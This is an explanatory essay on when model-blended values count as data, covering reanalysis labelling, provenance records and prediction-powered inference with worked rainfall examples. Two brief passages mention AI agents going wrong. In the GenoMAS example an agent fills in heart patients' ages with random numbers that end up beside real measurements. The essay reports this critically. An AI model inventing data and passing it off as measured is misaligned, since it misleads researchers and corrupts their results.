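Other sciences besides meteorology mix data with models. In *Towards a Taxonomy of the Model-Ladenness of Data*, Bokulich distinguishes seven ways scientists use models to produce datasets, with examples from the earth sciences.

| Type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Turns the quantity measured into the one wanted | The travel time of sound into the depth of a rock layer |
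| Correction | Removes unwanted influences | Gravity readings without the effects of latitude, height and terrain |
| Interpolation | Estimates values between measured points | Magnetic maps for finding ore |
| Scaling | Moves values from one scale to another | Water flow in small sediment samples applied to a whole aquifer |
| Fusion | Combines different kinds of evidence | Volcanic ash, fossils and magnetic reversals in one timeline |
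| Assimilation | Combines measurements with a running model, according to their uncertainties | Ground movement and magma models for forecasting eruptions |
| Synthetic data | Generates values without measuring anything | An artificial fossil record for testing correction methods |

A reanalysis can involve several of these at once. Synthetic data differ from the others because no physical interaction with the world produced them. Bokulich includes them because they are useful for testing the other methods. For example, a researcher can start with an artificial fossil record, delete parts of it in a realistic way, and see whether a correction method recovers the original.

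Bokulich's abstract describes data that models have processed as "typically more accurate and reliable" than raw data, but her conclusion claims only that they can be better in some instances. Her examples support the weaker claim. Gravity readings are a strong case, because the correction for latitude alone can reach 5,000 milligals (a milligal is a hundred-thousandth of a metre per second squared), and the readings are useless for finding geological faults without such corrections. But she chose examples of methods that work, and showing that processed data are typically better would also require counting the cases in which processing made them worse. She acknowledges that careless processing can introduce false patterns, and that nobody can tell whether processing has helped without looking at the details.

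### Empirical, simulated or measured

A common argument against treating simulation output as data is that the computer never comes into contact with the thing it simulates. Lusk (2015), in *Computer simulation and the features of novel empirical data*, answers that strictly requiring contact would also exclude most measurements. A mercury thermometer gives the length of a column of mercury, and the temperature is inferred from a known relationship between the two. A tree's age is similarly inferred from a count of its rings. A simulation can also draw an inference from a measurement, as when astronomers use the measured positions of the planets to calculate where they were last year.

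Lusk sets three conditions for calling the output empirical: the simulation must start from measurements, someone must be able to assess its accuracy, and the output must have a stated uncertainty. In a large simulation, only the values that the measurements influenced qualify. Contact with the world is not enough. Lusk gives the example of a device that produces a random number whenever it touches water, which would give no information about the depth of a lake.

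Some philosophers also object that a calculation from known inputs cannot produce anything new. Lusk replies that many ordinary measurements are also calculated from known inputs. The 59% humidity follows from two temperatures and a pressure, yet people treat it as new information.

Lehtinen and Raerinne (2023), in *Simulated Data in Empirical Science*, distinguish computation from simulation by whether the credibility of the process depends on imitating a target. Averaging is a computation because it is trustworthy if the arithmetic is right, so an average of empirical data is still empirical. A simulation is trustworthy only if the model, or the data it produces, successfully imitates its target. Reanalysis depends on a model that imitates the climate system, so its output is simulated, however many observations went into it.

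They criticise Lusk for treating data as empirical whenever any measurements went into the model. This is not quite fair, because Lusk also requires an assessment of the error. Their distinction is still useful because it identifies an important way a reanalysis value can go wrong, which is that the model may not behave like the atmosphere. They do not regard simulated data as inferior, and they describe reanalysis as a clear improvement on the incomplete and biased records that went into it.

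Philosophers also disagree about whether such values are measurements. According to the project report on Grantome, a simulation is not a measurement by itself but can be part of one. Giordani and Mari (2026), in *Measurement and simulation*, agree that it can be part of the calculation in an indirect measurement. They disagree with Parker's further claim that a measurement can give a value for a time other than when the instruments took their readings. They argue that a measurement requires an instrument to interact with the object, and that such interactions are local. Otherwise it would be possible to measure something that does not exist, and a good weather forecast could count as a measurement of tomorrow's temperature.

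Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, treats simulation results as evidence without calling them measurements. They are often higher-order evidence, meaning they indicate that the observations and physical laws behind the simulation support a certain conclusion. Similarly, when a reliable pathologist tells a patient that a tumour is benign, the statement is evidence that medical evidence for this exists, even if the patient never sees it. A user should therefore not count a forecast and the observations that went into it as two separate pieces of evidence.

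Whether a blended value counts as data depends on whether the simulation is reliable for the question at hand. A forecasting system could be very reliable for next-day temperatures at Heathrow over the coming year and much less reliable for those at all major European airports over five years.

### Judging data by their purpose

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, argue that data are representations and that people should judge them by whether they are good enough for a particular purpose. Suppose a rain gauge contains 35 mm of water, and a correction for wind raises the estimate to 41 mm. The first figure may be too low and the second slightly too high, but either is good enough to show that between 10 and 100 mm of rain fell. A year of uncorrected readings might give a total that is 8% off, which is good enough for someone who needs the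 annual rainfall to within 10%, but not for someone who needs it to within 5%. The second person may still be able to use the readings if wind records and a good correction equation are available.

On this view, an error matters only if it affects the purpose the data are used for. A method for dating rocks may be wrong by several million years and still show whether an asteroid impact and the extinction of the dinosaurs happened at the same time, if the error is the same for both. Similarly, a reanalysis that is always 1 °C too warm in some region can still rank that region's summers correctly by temperature.

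Bokulich and Parker argue that the causes that produced a record limit what it can be evidence for. This is their reply to the objection that almost anything is good enough for some purpose, so anything could count as data. Rain and wind both affect how much water is in a rain gauge, so a meteorologist can use the reading to estimate rainfall or, given a good rainfall figure from elsewhere, to estimate the wind, but not to estimate the mass of a distant asteroid. Bokulich and Parker also define data as records of an inquiry that involves interacting with the world.

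In the GenoMAS example, an AI agent assigned random ages to heart patients. The patients' real ages played no part in producing those numbers, so the numbers are not evidence about any patient. They might be good enough for checking that a program can read the file.

The reply is less decisive for a blended value, because the value's causes include measurements and a model. The reply also leaves a gap, because under one of Bokulich and Parker's definitions, data are adequate if using them would achieve the purpose in that instance. A made-up age of 61 could meet this definition by luck if the patient is 61. Researchers need a reason to expect success before they use a value, and for a blended value that usually means knowing something about its error.

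### Three test cases

The positions differ on whether three values count as data: a reanalysis temperature in a region full of weather stations, a reanalysis rainfall figure, and an AI estimate of the temperature in a village without a station. None of these philosophers discusses all three, so the table applies their criteria to some cases they did not write about.

| Position | Temperature near many stations | Reanalysis rainfall | AI estimate for the village |
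|---|---|---|---|
| Parker, on reanalyses | Comparable to an observation | Doubtful while its error is poorly understood | Depends on how well its error is understood |
| Lusk | Empirical | Empirical only if its error can be assessed | Empirical if it starts from measurements and its error can be assessed |
| Lehtinen and Raerinne | Simulated, possibly very accurate | Simulated | Probably simulated |
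| Giordani and Mari | Possibly an indirect measurement | Closer to a prediction | Closer to a prediction |
| Bokulich and Parker | Good enough for many purposes | Good enough for fewer purposes | Depends on the purpose and the user's resources |

The temperature is the easy case because thermometers in the area measured the air in question, the analysis moved towards their readings, and the centre can check the result against stations it left out. The choice of name matters little in practice, because nobody in this debate would stop a researcher from using the value to compare two summers.

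Rainfall is a harder case, even though thousands of temperature, humidity and wind readings shaped the forecast that produced it. Rainfall is generally harder for models to predict than temperature, and Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that observations do not constrain it well in reanalyses. The use of observations to produce a value therefore does not settle whether the value is usable. A reanalysis might be good enough to show that a large region had a wet month but useless for deciding whether a particular farm had 20 mm on Tuesday. A gauge on the farm would be much better for that question, even without a wind correction.

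Suppose the AI estimate comes from AI-DOP, ECMWF's observation-only model. The village had no instrument, but instruments in nearby towns influenced the estimate. The developers can hide some stations from the system and compare its predictions with those stations' readings. If the village lies between such stations in similar terrain, the errors in this test are a good guide to the error in the village. They are a much weaker guide for a valley in Antarctica, because few of the test stations are in places like it. The Antarctic value may look just as plausible on the map, but the error estimate does not cover it.

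A comparison with the 1985 Pacific temperature suggests the same conclusion. A ship's thermometer may have been in contact with the air there, unlike ERA5's short forecast, but which was closer to the truth depends on their errors. Contact helps explain why a value could carry information about a place, but it does not guarantee that the value is accurate.

### A rule for using blended values

The most defensible rule gives each consideration a different job:

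1. State the claim that the value has to support, including the quantity, place, period and scale, and decide how large an error the claim can tolerate.
2. Find out which measurements influenced the value. If none did, treat it as simulation output, even if it looks realistic.
3. Look for an estimate of its error at the scale of the claim. The estimate should come from measurements that did not go into the value, made in similar places and conditions.
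4. If the error is small enough for the claim, use the value as data for that claim, and keep its origin and error with it. If the error is too large or unknown, treat the value as a prediction that still needs testing.
5. Do not use the value as independent evidence for a model that helped to produce it, or for one that shares that model's assumptions.

Suppose the AI system estimates a maximum temperature of 30.8 °C in the village. At similar stations whose data it had not used, its estimates were 0.2 °C too warm on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9 °C. Correcting for the bias gives 30.6 °C, and the true value is probably between 28.8 and 32.4 °C. A researcher can use the estimate as data for the claim that the temperature passed 28 °C, but not for the claim that it passed 30 °C. If the village is on a mountain and all the test stations are in valleys, the researcher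 should not rely on the estimate for either claim.

The standard depends on the purpose, and whether a value meets it depends on what is known about its error. Contact with the world matters less, mainly for excluding values such as the random ages. The rule is hard to satisfy because many blended values have no error estimate for the right scale and place. When an estimate is missing, Parker thinks it is reasonable to give users other information about trustworthiness, such as whether a grid point lies within range of a rain radar.

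### Where the answers still differ

People who follow this rule can still disagree about names. If a model fills a gap using nearby measurements, Lusk could call the value "empirical" where Lehtinen and Raerinne would call it "simulated". The designers of a database with only these two categories would have to choose one. Giordani and Mari would also object to calling the value a measurement, however accurate it was, because they want readers to be able to infer from that word that an instrument interacted with the object. Their concern is reasonable, since people often trust a measurement without asking how it was made.

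Parker's account of evidence also differs from the rule above on values that no measurement directly influenced. Suppose one of the free-running AI models in the AIMIP comparison gave reliable averages for summer rainfall. Under Parker's account, those averages could support claims about the real climate. Under the rule above, which is stricter, they count as predictions, because the model's errors in a changing climate may differ from its errors in the years used to test it.

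AI makes this disagreement harder to resolve, because measurements can also enter a model through its training. Lusk mainly discusses simulations that take measurements as their starting values, and does not say whether training on past measurements provides the necessary connection to the world. Lehtinen and Raerinne hold that adjusting a simulation's settings to fit empirical data does not make its output empirical, and the same reasoning probably applies to a trained network. On that view, a network's temperature estimate for an unmeasured village is simulated even if all its training data came from thermometers.

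## Labelling each value by how it was made

The dispute over whether a blended value is "empirical" or "simulated" matters less if the value comes with a record of how it was made. The first long American reanalysis provided a simple record of this kind in 1996, sorting every variable into one of four classes by how far observations or the model determined it.

### Four letters from 1996

Kalnay and colleagues define the classes this way:

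| Class | What determines the values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Observations have a strong influence | Wind and temperature well above the ground |
| B | Observations affect the values directly, but the model also has a very strong influence | Humidity, air temperature at two metres |
| C | The model alone, while assimilation of other variables keeps it close to the real atmosphere | Rainfall, clouds, heat exchange between the surface and the air |
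| D | Long-term averages or fixed maps that do not depend on the model | The land-sea mask, the resistance of plants to losing water |

Humidity shows why class B exists. The assimilation uses moisture measurements from balloons and satellites. But the amount of moisture that the model's tropical air can hold depends on how the model represents thunderstorms, and some representations dry the air more than others. The humidity values are therefore biased towards the model's own climate even where there are measurements.

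The team describes the classification as "necessarily somewhat subjective". The full list, in the Climate Prediction Center's *Intercomparison of the NCEP/NCAR and the NASA/DAO Reanalyses (1985-1993)*, rates surface pressure A in one file, B in another and C in a third. This is probably partly because the file with the C holds only short forecasts, whereas the other two also hold analyses. A user who had heard that "surface pressure is class A" could have opened a file where it is rated B or C.

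The letters describe a value's origin, which is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the south-eastern United States, the model's summer air was colder and drier than the real air. Balloon data added moisture at each analysis, and the model removed it as rain in the next six-hour forecast. In the May averages for 1985 to 1989, the reanalysis rainfall there, a class C value, is almost twice the observed amount. Yet class C rainfall reproduced the shift in tropical rain between the El Niño summer of 1987 and the following summer, although the change over the Pacific was too weak. Kalnay and colleagues say that class C values can be as accurate as any other available estimate where the model is realistic.

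The letters also don't show differences between places. The height of a pressure surface is a class A variable everywhere. The team tested how much these heights depended on the model by calculating monthly averages with different versions of it. For the 200 hPa surface, roughly 12 km up, the averages typically differed by about 6 m in the northern hemisphere and 30 m in the southern, where there were far fewer balloons.

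### Why the letters may return

Abel, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reanalyses in the Age of Machine Learning*, want producers to use variable classes again. Assimilation methods and model physics have become more complicated. Observations still constrain some variables in a reanalysis much better than others, and more of the users now come from machine learning and may not know this. Abel and colleagues warn that vague terms and poor documentation can lead to flawed AI models, and to evaluations that give an unrealistic picture of how well a model matches observations.

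A network trained on the doubled rainfall would learn to produce too much rain over the south-eastern United States, and testing it on the same reanalysis would not reveal the error. One meteorologist whom Martin and Lin interviewed called this kind of training "a model training a model". A class C label would give the developers a reason to test against rain gauges, though it would not correct the rainfall data.

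Abel and colleagues also want to reserve the word "reanalysis" for datasets that explicitly blend observations with a model through data assimilation. They point to a growing number of "reanalysis adjacent" datasets, which are called reanalyses or used like them but don't fit that definition.

The label "reanalysis" could mislead users of CONUS404, a dataset for the contiguous United States on a 4 km grid. *CONUS404 and CONUS404 PGW*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR), calls it a "hydroclimate reanalysis". The federal data catalogue's entry, *CONUS404* (2023), describes it as the output of a regional weather model forced with ERA5. Going by that description, observations reached CONUS404 only through ERA5. Someone who reads "reanalysis" could reasonably assume that local weather stations had corrected the 4 km values, but nothing in the catalogue entry suggests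 that they did. The dataset may still be excellent for modelling rivers, one of its intended uses.

The strict definition would probably also exclude the 42-year reconstruction that ECMWF made with AIFS-DOP, because that network learned from observations alone and has no separate model forecast to blend them with. The exclusion seems a little awkward because the reconstruction does the same job as a reanalysis, but the two have different weaknesses, and a shared name would hide the difference.

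Besides clearer terms, Abel and colleagues ask producers to classify variables, describe the uncertainty of each, and be more open about how they made the data. Users have to check whether a dataset suits their purpose. An online guide from NCAR already advises them to find out which variables are constrained by observations and to compare several reanalyses. But it also says that a reanalysis shows "what actually happened", which is far too strong for class C variables. Without labels in the data, users who follow the guide's advice have to look up each variable themselves.

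### A label that a program can check

An experienced climate scientist can often make up for a missing label. An AI agent that finds a file, analyses it and writes up the result may not. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, propose a set of requirements for data that such agents use. AWARE stands for actionable, well-described, auditable, recipe-equipped and epistemically labelled. The last requirement means that the producer must state two things in a form that software can read:

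- what kind of dataset it is, such as the output of a free-running model, an assimilated reanalysis, a satellite retrieval or a set of on-site observations
- what users may validly compare it with.

The second part comes from the group's experience with one of its own systems, which calculated future climate change by subtracting a reanalysis of the recent past from the future values of several climate models. The difference contained the expected change plus the models' bias relative to the reanalysis.

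Suppose a region's recent average temperature is 14.0 °C in the reanalysis. A climate model that runs 1.5 °C too warm gives 15.5 °C for the same years and 17.5 °C for the 2080s. Subtracting the reanalysis average from the 2080s figure gives a warming of 3.5 °C. Subtracting the model's own recent average instead gives 2.0 °C, because the bias is in both numbers and cancels.

In the real case, the mistake produced false warming and most of an apparent drying of the region. Both datasets were correct and followed the metadata standards, so no file checker would have flagged an error. An outside review found the mistake. The remedy, subtracting each model's own historical run, was standard practice, but nobody had documented it with the data.

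The relevant metadata standard, the Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions, covers variable names, units, calendars and grids. Its "source" attribute lets producers describe in free text where the data came from. One producer might write "ERA5", another "ECMWF reanalysis" and a third the version number of the forecasting system. A person would see that these mean roughly the same thing, but a program has no fixed list to check them against. The attribute also has no place for comparison rules. In the baseline incident, the agent could have subtracted one file from the other even if both had perfect "source" entries.

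Kuznetsov and colleagues sketch a better label for one climate model's sea-surface temperatures. The label classes the data as free-running model output. It allows comparison with observations only for the overall distribution of values, because the model's 1998 is unrelated to the real El Niño of 1998. For comparison with reanalyses, it adds the caveat "non_independent_bias_bearing".

That caveat might not have prevented the incident, because the agent would still have had to work out that a bias makes the subtraction invalid. A rule that names the operation would be safer, such as "to calculate a change, subtract this model's own historical run". The four classes also have no obvious place for a temperature that a neural network filled in from nearby stations. It is model output, but the stations' readings constrain it, so it is not free-running.

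AWARE is still a proposal. The paper suggests testing it by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the extra labels and counting the errors that would go unnoticed. The test would also count the hours people spent writing the labels, which may be hard to justify.

### One label per dataset, per variable or per value

Climate archives have mostly labelled whole datasets by putting them in separate collections. Researchers who evaluate climate models can take observational products from obs4MIPs and reanalyses from ana4MIPs, both formatted like climate-model output. This takes little effort and would help an agent choose a baseline. But a reanalysis in ana4MIPs has the same label for its winds and its rainfall, and a product in obs4MIPs may include satellite retrievals or values interpolated between stations. A file copied out of either collection also loses its label unless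 its own metadata repeats it.

Labels for each variable, like the 1996 letters, separate wind from rainfall. Assigning them takes expert judgement, and a dataset can have many variables. CONUS404, for example, has nearly 200 two-dimensional ones. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that making a single archive searchable in plain language required rewriting 1,768 short descriptions of variables, experiments and models, and partly guessing what they meant. Language models can draft such entries for experts to check.

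A variable has one label for every place and year, which can hide differences in how its values were made. The 1996 list puts air temperature at two metres in class B. That would be fair for ERA5 over Europe, but over the open sea the surface analysis keeps the short forecast, so the variable behaves like class C.

Only a label on each value can show how that value was made. In the earlier example with one thermometer, the expected error was 0.45 °C at the station, 0.89 °C in the village and 1.0 °C at places too far away for the reading to have any effect. All three values are two-metre temperatures from the same system, but the first has less than half the expected error of the third.

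One objection to labelling every value is the storage it needs. A global grid with 31 km spacing has about 530,000 cells, so one hourly surface variable needs about 4.6 billion labels a year, or 4.6 GB at one byte each before compression. Compression should reduce this a lot, because neighbouring cells usually have the same label.

The 1996 team recorded the history of its observations instead. Its archive keeps each observation with its source, every quality-control decision, any changes, and the value the model had forecast. The team estimated that forty years of these records would take about 920 GB, more than four times the space of its standard maps on pressure levels. Researchers can use the archive to find which measurements were available near a given value, but they have to check each value separately.

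| Label on each | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | One entry | Differences between variables, such as wind and rainfall |
| Variable | A judgement for each of up to a few hundred variables | Differences between places and between years |
| Value | Billions of entries a year for each surface variable | Errors that neighbouring values share |

The last gap in the table matters to anyone who calculates an average. If a thousand cells each have an error of 1.0 °C, their average could be nearly exact or almost 1.0 °C off, depending on whether the errors are independent. Labels on single values cannot show whether they are, so the producer has to describe the shared errors separately.

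### How labels get lost

Ordinary data processing can corrupt even a good label. Suppose a dataset marks each cell with a code: 1 for observed, 2 for assimilated and 3 for filled in. When a researcher moves the data to a coarser grid, the software averages the codes along with the temperatures. A cell marked 1 and a cell marked 3 become one cell marked 2, although no assimilation took place. The error is easy to miss because 2 is a valid code. The coarser file should instead store the fraction of each kind of value in each cell, here half observed and half filled in.

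Regridding can also damage the values. The Climate Prediction Center warns against using the interpolated fields on one of its CD-ROMs for budget studies, which track where energy or water goes and need the original data. The producers averaged the heating fields over time before converting them to a different set of vertical levels. This conversion is inexact and can give questionable values near the ground. Users who receive a copy of those fields without the warning see no sign of the problem.

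Merging has a different problem, because a file with two kinds of value may have room for only one description. Suppose the village gets a thermometer on 20 July. Its July record then has 19 filled-in maximum temperatures and 12 measured ones. If the filled-in values are 0.2 °C too warm on average, the monthly mean is about 0.12 °C too warm, and the next July, with 31 measured values, will look about 0.12 °C cooler by comparison than it should. The error is small, but it would recur in the same direction in every village that got a thermometer. The invented ages in the GenoMAS example ended up beside real measurements in much the same way.

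Format conversion can separate data from their description, and sometimes it changes the data. HyTEST's *CONUS404 Data* offers a copy of CONUS404 in Zarr, a format designed for cloud storage. HyTEST explains on its web page that five radiation variables differ from the original output because the project recalculated them, as the weather model's manual directs. A paper that cites only "CONUS404" leaves readers unsure which version the study used. Some formats depend on outside documents even without conversion. Weather centres exchange much of their data in GRIB, which software can interpret only with code tables that the World Meteorological Organization keeps separately.

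A missing processing step can do more harm than a missing label. While producing the 1996 reanalysis, the team calculated wind speeds over the sea from satellite data in an archive prepared for climate research. In March 1995 they discovered that the data for July 1987 to December 1991 lacked a standard conversion of the instrument's signal. The winds were about 2 metres per second too strong, which raised the estimated exchange of heat and moisture with the ocean by 5 to 10%. The reanalysis puts those exchanges in class C, meaning that no observations affect them directly, so nobody would have suspected a satellite from the letter. The team could trace the fault because they knew which inputs they had used for which years. They left these winds out of the first version.

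### A full record for one value

The following invented record shows what a useful label for an AI-generated value would contain. It describes the village's maximum temperature from the previous section. Here the gap-filling system is a generative model of the kind that *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* evaluates. Such a model learns from ERA5 what realistic weather maps look like, then generates a map that also agrees with the day's station readings.

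| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Maximum air temperature at two metres, village centre, 14 July 2025 |
| Value | 30.6 °C (model output of 30.8 °C minus a known bias of 0.2 °C) |
| Origin label | Filled in; no instrument at this place on this date |
| Share from current observations | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation of 0.9 °C for one place on one day, measured at 40 withheld stations in similar terrain |
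| Model and version | VillageFill 2.1 |
| Training data | ERA5 two-metre temperature, 1980–2020 |
| Inputs | Readings from 11 stations within 80 km, listed by identifier; quality-control version 3 |
| Permitted comparisons | Thermometers that did not supply inputs; other days from the same model version |
| Permitted with a caveat | ERA5, which is not independent of this value |
| Not permitted | Testing ERA5 or a model trained on it; serving as the baseline for a climate model's future values |
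| Owner | A named person who answers questions and corrects errors |

The record gives the temperature before and after the bias correction. If it gave only 30.8 °C and a bias of 0.2 °C, the next user could not tell whether someone had already subtracted the bias, and might subtract it again or not at all.

The producers can estimate the share from current observations by raising all 11 station readings by 1 °C, running the model again with the same random settings, and measuring how far the village's temperature rises. They cannot calculate the usual observation influence, because the village has no matching observation. Here the temperature rises by 0.6 °C, so the share is roughly 0.6, and the other 0.4 comes from what the network learned from ERA5. The result is approximate, since a network may respond differently to a larger change or on a day with different weather. It also covers only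 that day's readings. Older measurements, perhaps from some of the same stations, are already in ERA5 and so in the training data.

One good reason to name the training data is that two networks trained on ERA5 may agree about the village because both learned the same error. *AICON* (2026) describes a weather model trained on ICON-DREAM, a reanalysis based on the German weather service's forecasting system, whose physical model and assimilation method differ from ERA5's. If a network trained on ICON-DREAM gave a similar temperature for the village, the agreement would be better evidence, although the two reanalyses probably share many observations.

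The uncertainty entry lists the conditions in which it holds, so a reader can see that it does not cover monthly averages. The producers should also record whether ERA5 assimilated data from the 40 test stations in the training years, because that would make the test less independent than it appears.

Producers rarely write down the limits on what their data can support. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a survey of 4,041 papers describing datasets, in which 8% stated how far the data could be generalised. The comparison rules are probably the hardest part of the record to write, because the producer has to foresee mistakes. The baseline incident helps identify one such mistake. The village value combines a day's weather with the tendencies of one particular network, so subtracting it from a climate model's future temperature would repeat the agent's mistake on a smaller scale.

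Producers don't have to store most of the record billions of times. The model, its version, the training data and the comparison rules are the same throughout a release, and the input list is the same for every value in the area that day. Each of these can be stored once, with a short reference to them attached to every value. Only the temperature, the origin label, the share and the uncertainty change from cell to cell, and the label compresses well.

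The reference has to point to a fixed version. If the makers of VillageFill release version 2.2 and it gives 30.1 °C for the same day, they should publish a new record and keep the old one, since someone may already have used 30.6 °C in a study of heat deaths.

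## Weighting model-generated values in an analysis

With origin labels, an analyst can tell filled-in values from measured ones, but still has to decide how much each kind should count in a calculation that uses both, such as a regional average. Counting every value equally is usually a mistake, because the filled-in values tend to be far more numerous and may all be wrong in the same direction.

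### Why predictions cannot stand in for measurements

Suppose an AI model estimates July rainfall at 10,000 farms that have no rain gauge. Its predictions average 52 mm, with a spread (standard deviation) of 9 mm. An analyst who treats them as gauge readings would calculate the usual 95% interval:

52 ± 1.96 × 9 / √10,000 = 52 ± 0.18

The interval, 51.8 to 52.2 mm, allows for chance in which farms the sample includes but not for error in the model. If the model's figures are 3 mm too high on average, the true average is 49 mm, far outside the interval. More predictions would make this worse, because with a million farms the interval would shrink to ±0.02 mm around the same wrong value.

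Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that analysts who treat predictions as the truth can get narrow intervals around the wrong quantity, while those who ignore the predictions get wider intervals than necessary because they lose useful information.

### Correcting the average with measured farms

Suppose 100 other farms, picked at random from the same region, have trusted gauges. Their readings have a spread of 10 mm, so the gauges alone give the regional average to within about 2.0 mm. The analyst also runs the AI model for these 100 farms and subtracts each prediction from the farm's gauge reading. The differences average −3 mm and have a spread of 4 mm.

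Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, adds this average difference to the average prediction:

estimate = average prediction + average of (measured − predicted) = 52 + (−3) = 49 mm

The two averages come from separate groups of farms, so their variances add:

standard error = √(9² / 10,000 + 4² / 100) = √(0.0081 + 0.16) = 0.41 mm

The 95% interval is 49 ± 0.80 mm, less than half as wide as the interval from the gauges alone. Matching that width with gauges alone would take about 595 of them.

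The method does not require knowing how the AI model produces its numbers. Any bias in the model shifts the average prediction and shifts the average difference by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two shifts cancel.

About 95% of the remaining variance comes from the 100 gauges. Going from 10,000 predictions to a million would only reduce the standard error from 0.41 to 0.40 mm, whereas adding another 100 gauges would reduce it to 0.30 mm. According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the number of measurements a study needs falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between predictions and measurements. Here the correlation is 0.92 and R² is 0.84, so about 17 gauges would give the ±2.0 mm that otherwise takes 100. The method's theory relies on large samples, so a cautious analyst would use more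 than 17.

Subtracting 3 mm from every farm's prediction would correct the average, but the individual values would still typically be about 4 mm off.

### Giving poor predictions less weight

If the AI model is poor, this basic method can give a wider interval than the gauges alone. Suppose the predictions still have a spread of 9 mm, but their correlation with the gauges is only 0.3. The differences then have a spread of 11.3 mm, larger than the spread of the rainfall itself, and the interval grows to ±2.2 mm.

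Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a tuning parameter, λ (lambda):

estimate = average measured + λ × (average prediction at the 10,000 farms − average prediction at the 100 farms)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the gauges. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the two averages in brackets come from the same model and the same population, so they differ only by chance. For an average, the most precise choice is

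λ = Cov(measured, predicted) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(predicted)]

where Cov is the covariance, Var is the variance, n is the number of measured cases and N is the number of cases with only a prediction. Analysts estimate λ from the data. The half-widths of the 95% intervals in the rainfall example are:

| Method | Good model (correlation 0.92) | Poor model (correlation 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges alone | ±2.0 mm | ±2.0 mm |
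| Basic correction (λ = 1) | ±0.8 mm | ±2.2 mm |
| Tuned correction | ±0.8 mm (λ = 1.01) | ±1.9 mm (λ = 0.33) |

Later papers give different ranges for λ. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) defines it as a constant between 0 and 1, as do Song and colleagues in most places. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow any real number and note that the best value can lie outside that range. The best value is 1.01 for the good model in the table, and negative when predictions tend to be low where measurements are high. 0 and 1 have the same meanings in all these sources and in the documentation for ppi_py, the software that implements the method.

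The range allowed for λ matters when a model ranks farms well but understates how much they differ. Suppose its predictions have a spread of 5 mm, the real spread is 10 mm, and the predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the gauges. The best λ is about 1.8, which stretches the predictions and gives an interval of ±0.9 mm. Capping λ at 1 widens the interval to ±1.2 mm. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest limiting λ to between 0 and 1 for some more complicated quantities, such as logistic regression coefficients, because the calculation may otherwise be hard to solve. They find that this usually makes little practical difference.

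The gauge average always has full weight, and λ sets only how strongly the predictions adjust it, so λ is not the share of the answer that comes from the model.

In their abstract, Angelopoulos and colleagues say that the tuned intervals always improve on those from measurements alone, but their proof covers large samples. For small samples, Song and colleagues cite a threshold from *No Free Lunch* (2025), by Mani and others. With normally distributed data, the tuned method helps only if the correlation between predictions and measurements, ignoring its sign, is above 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is 0.10 with 100 gauges, so the poor model just described is worth using. With 10 gauges it is 0.35, and the same model would make the estimate worse.

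### When the correction fails

The model must not have been trained on readings from the farms that supply the correction. If it has partly memorised those readings, its errors at those farms will be smaller than elsewhere. Suppose that, because of such training, the differences at the 100 farms averaged −1 mm with a spread of 1.5 mm. The corrected interval would run from 50.7 to 51.3 mm and miss the true value of 49 mm.

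Song and colleagues measured the effect of training a model on the same records later used for the correction, using 46,418 records of house prices, incomes, night-time lights and road lengths. When they trained the model on 1,000 separate records plus the 1,000 used for the correction, the 90% intervals for the effect of income contained the true value only 51% of the time and were about a third as wide as those from measurements alone. When they trained it only on the separate records, the tuned intervals contained the true value 89% of the time but were only 8% narrower than those from measurements alone. Reuse did little harm when the 1,000 records were a small part of a training set of 24,000.

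If no separately trained model exists, analysts can use cross-fitting. They divide the measured cases into, for example, five groups and predict each group with a model trained on the other four. In the house-price test, this gave valid intervals, though they were sometimes wider than those from measurements alone.

The measured farms must also come from the same population as the rest. Suppose 95 of the 100 gauges are on lowland farms, where the average difference is −3.2 mm, and five are on hill farms, where it is +0.8 mm. The overall average difference is still −3.0 mm. But if 30% of the region's farms are in the hills, the correct average is 0.7 × (−3.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 = −2.0 mm. The region's rainfall is then 50 mm, outside the interval of 48.2 to 49.8 mm. An analyst who knows which farms are in the hills can correct each group separately and weight the results by the groups' true shares.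 The interval widens to about ±1.2 mm because the hill correction is based on five gauges.

The analyst has to decide which population the average should describe. When measured and unmeasured cases differ in their features, the average over all cases is a different quantity from the average over the unmeasured ones (*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, 2026).

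Reweighting does not help if the chance of being measured depends on the outcome. Song and colleagues made expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to be in the measured group, and every method they tried gave biased answers, including the analysis of measurements alone. Ships' weather reports may have a similar problem, since captains steer around storms. A correction to ERA5's marine air temperatures based on those reports would mostly describe the weather captains choose to sail in. Comparing the features of measured and unmeasured cases can reveal differences in where people measured, but it cannot show whether the choice of what to measure depended on the missing outcomes.

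The standard error is valid only if the differences at the measured farms are independent, and in environmental data they often are not. If the 100 readings are ten Julys from each of ten gauges, and the model's error is nearly the same every year at a given gauge, they give about as much information on the bias as ten independent readings. The interval should then be about ±2.5 mm, not ±0.8 mm.

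Finally, the method treats the measurements as correct. If wind makes all the rain gauges catch 8% too little, the true average is about 53 mm, so correcting the estimate from 52 to 49 mm makes it less accurate.

### How well the method works in practice

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method where predictions are poor. They had language models imitate people answering surveys about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court, and used 100 real answers to correct each average. The uncorrected averages were wrong by 35 to 86% across four ways of generating answers, and the tuned correction reduced the error to between 3 and 5%.

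The gain in precision was small. It was measured as the number of real answers that would give the same precision without predictions. With 100 real answers, the best single result for the tuned correction was equivalent to 114, and most were below 107. The basic correction, with λ = 1, lost precision and was equivalent, on average, to between 57 and 68 answers. The tuned λ averaged 0.3 for one survey question and 0.15 or less for the other two, so the simulated answers had little weight.

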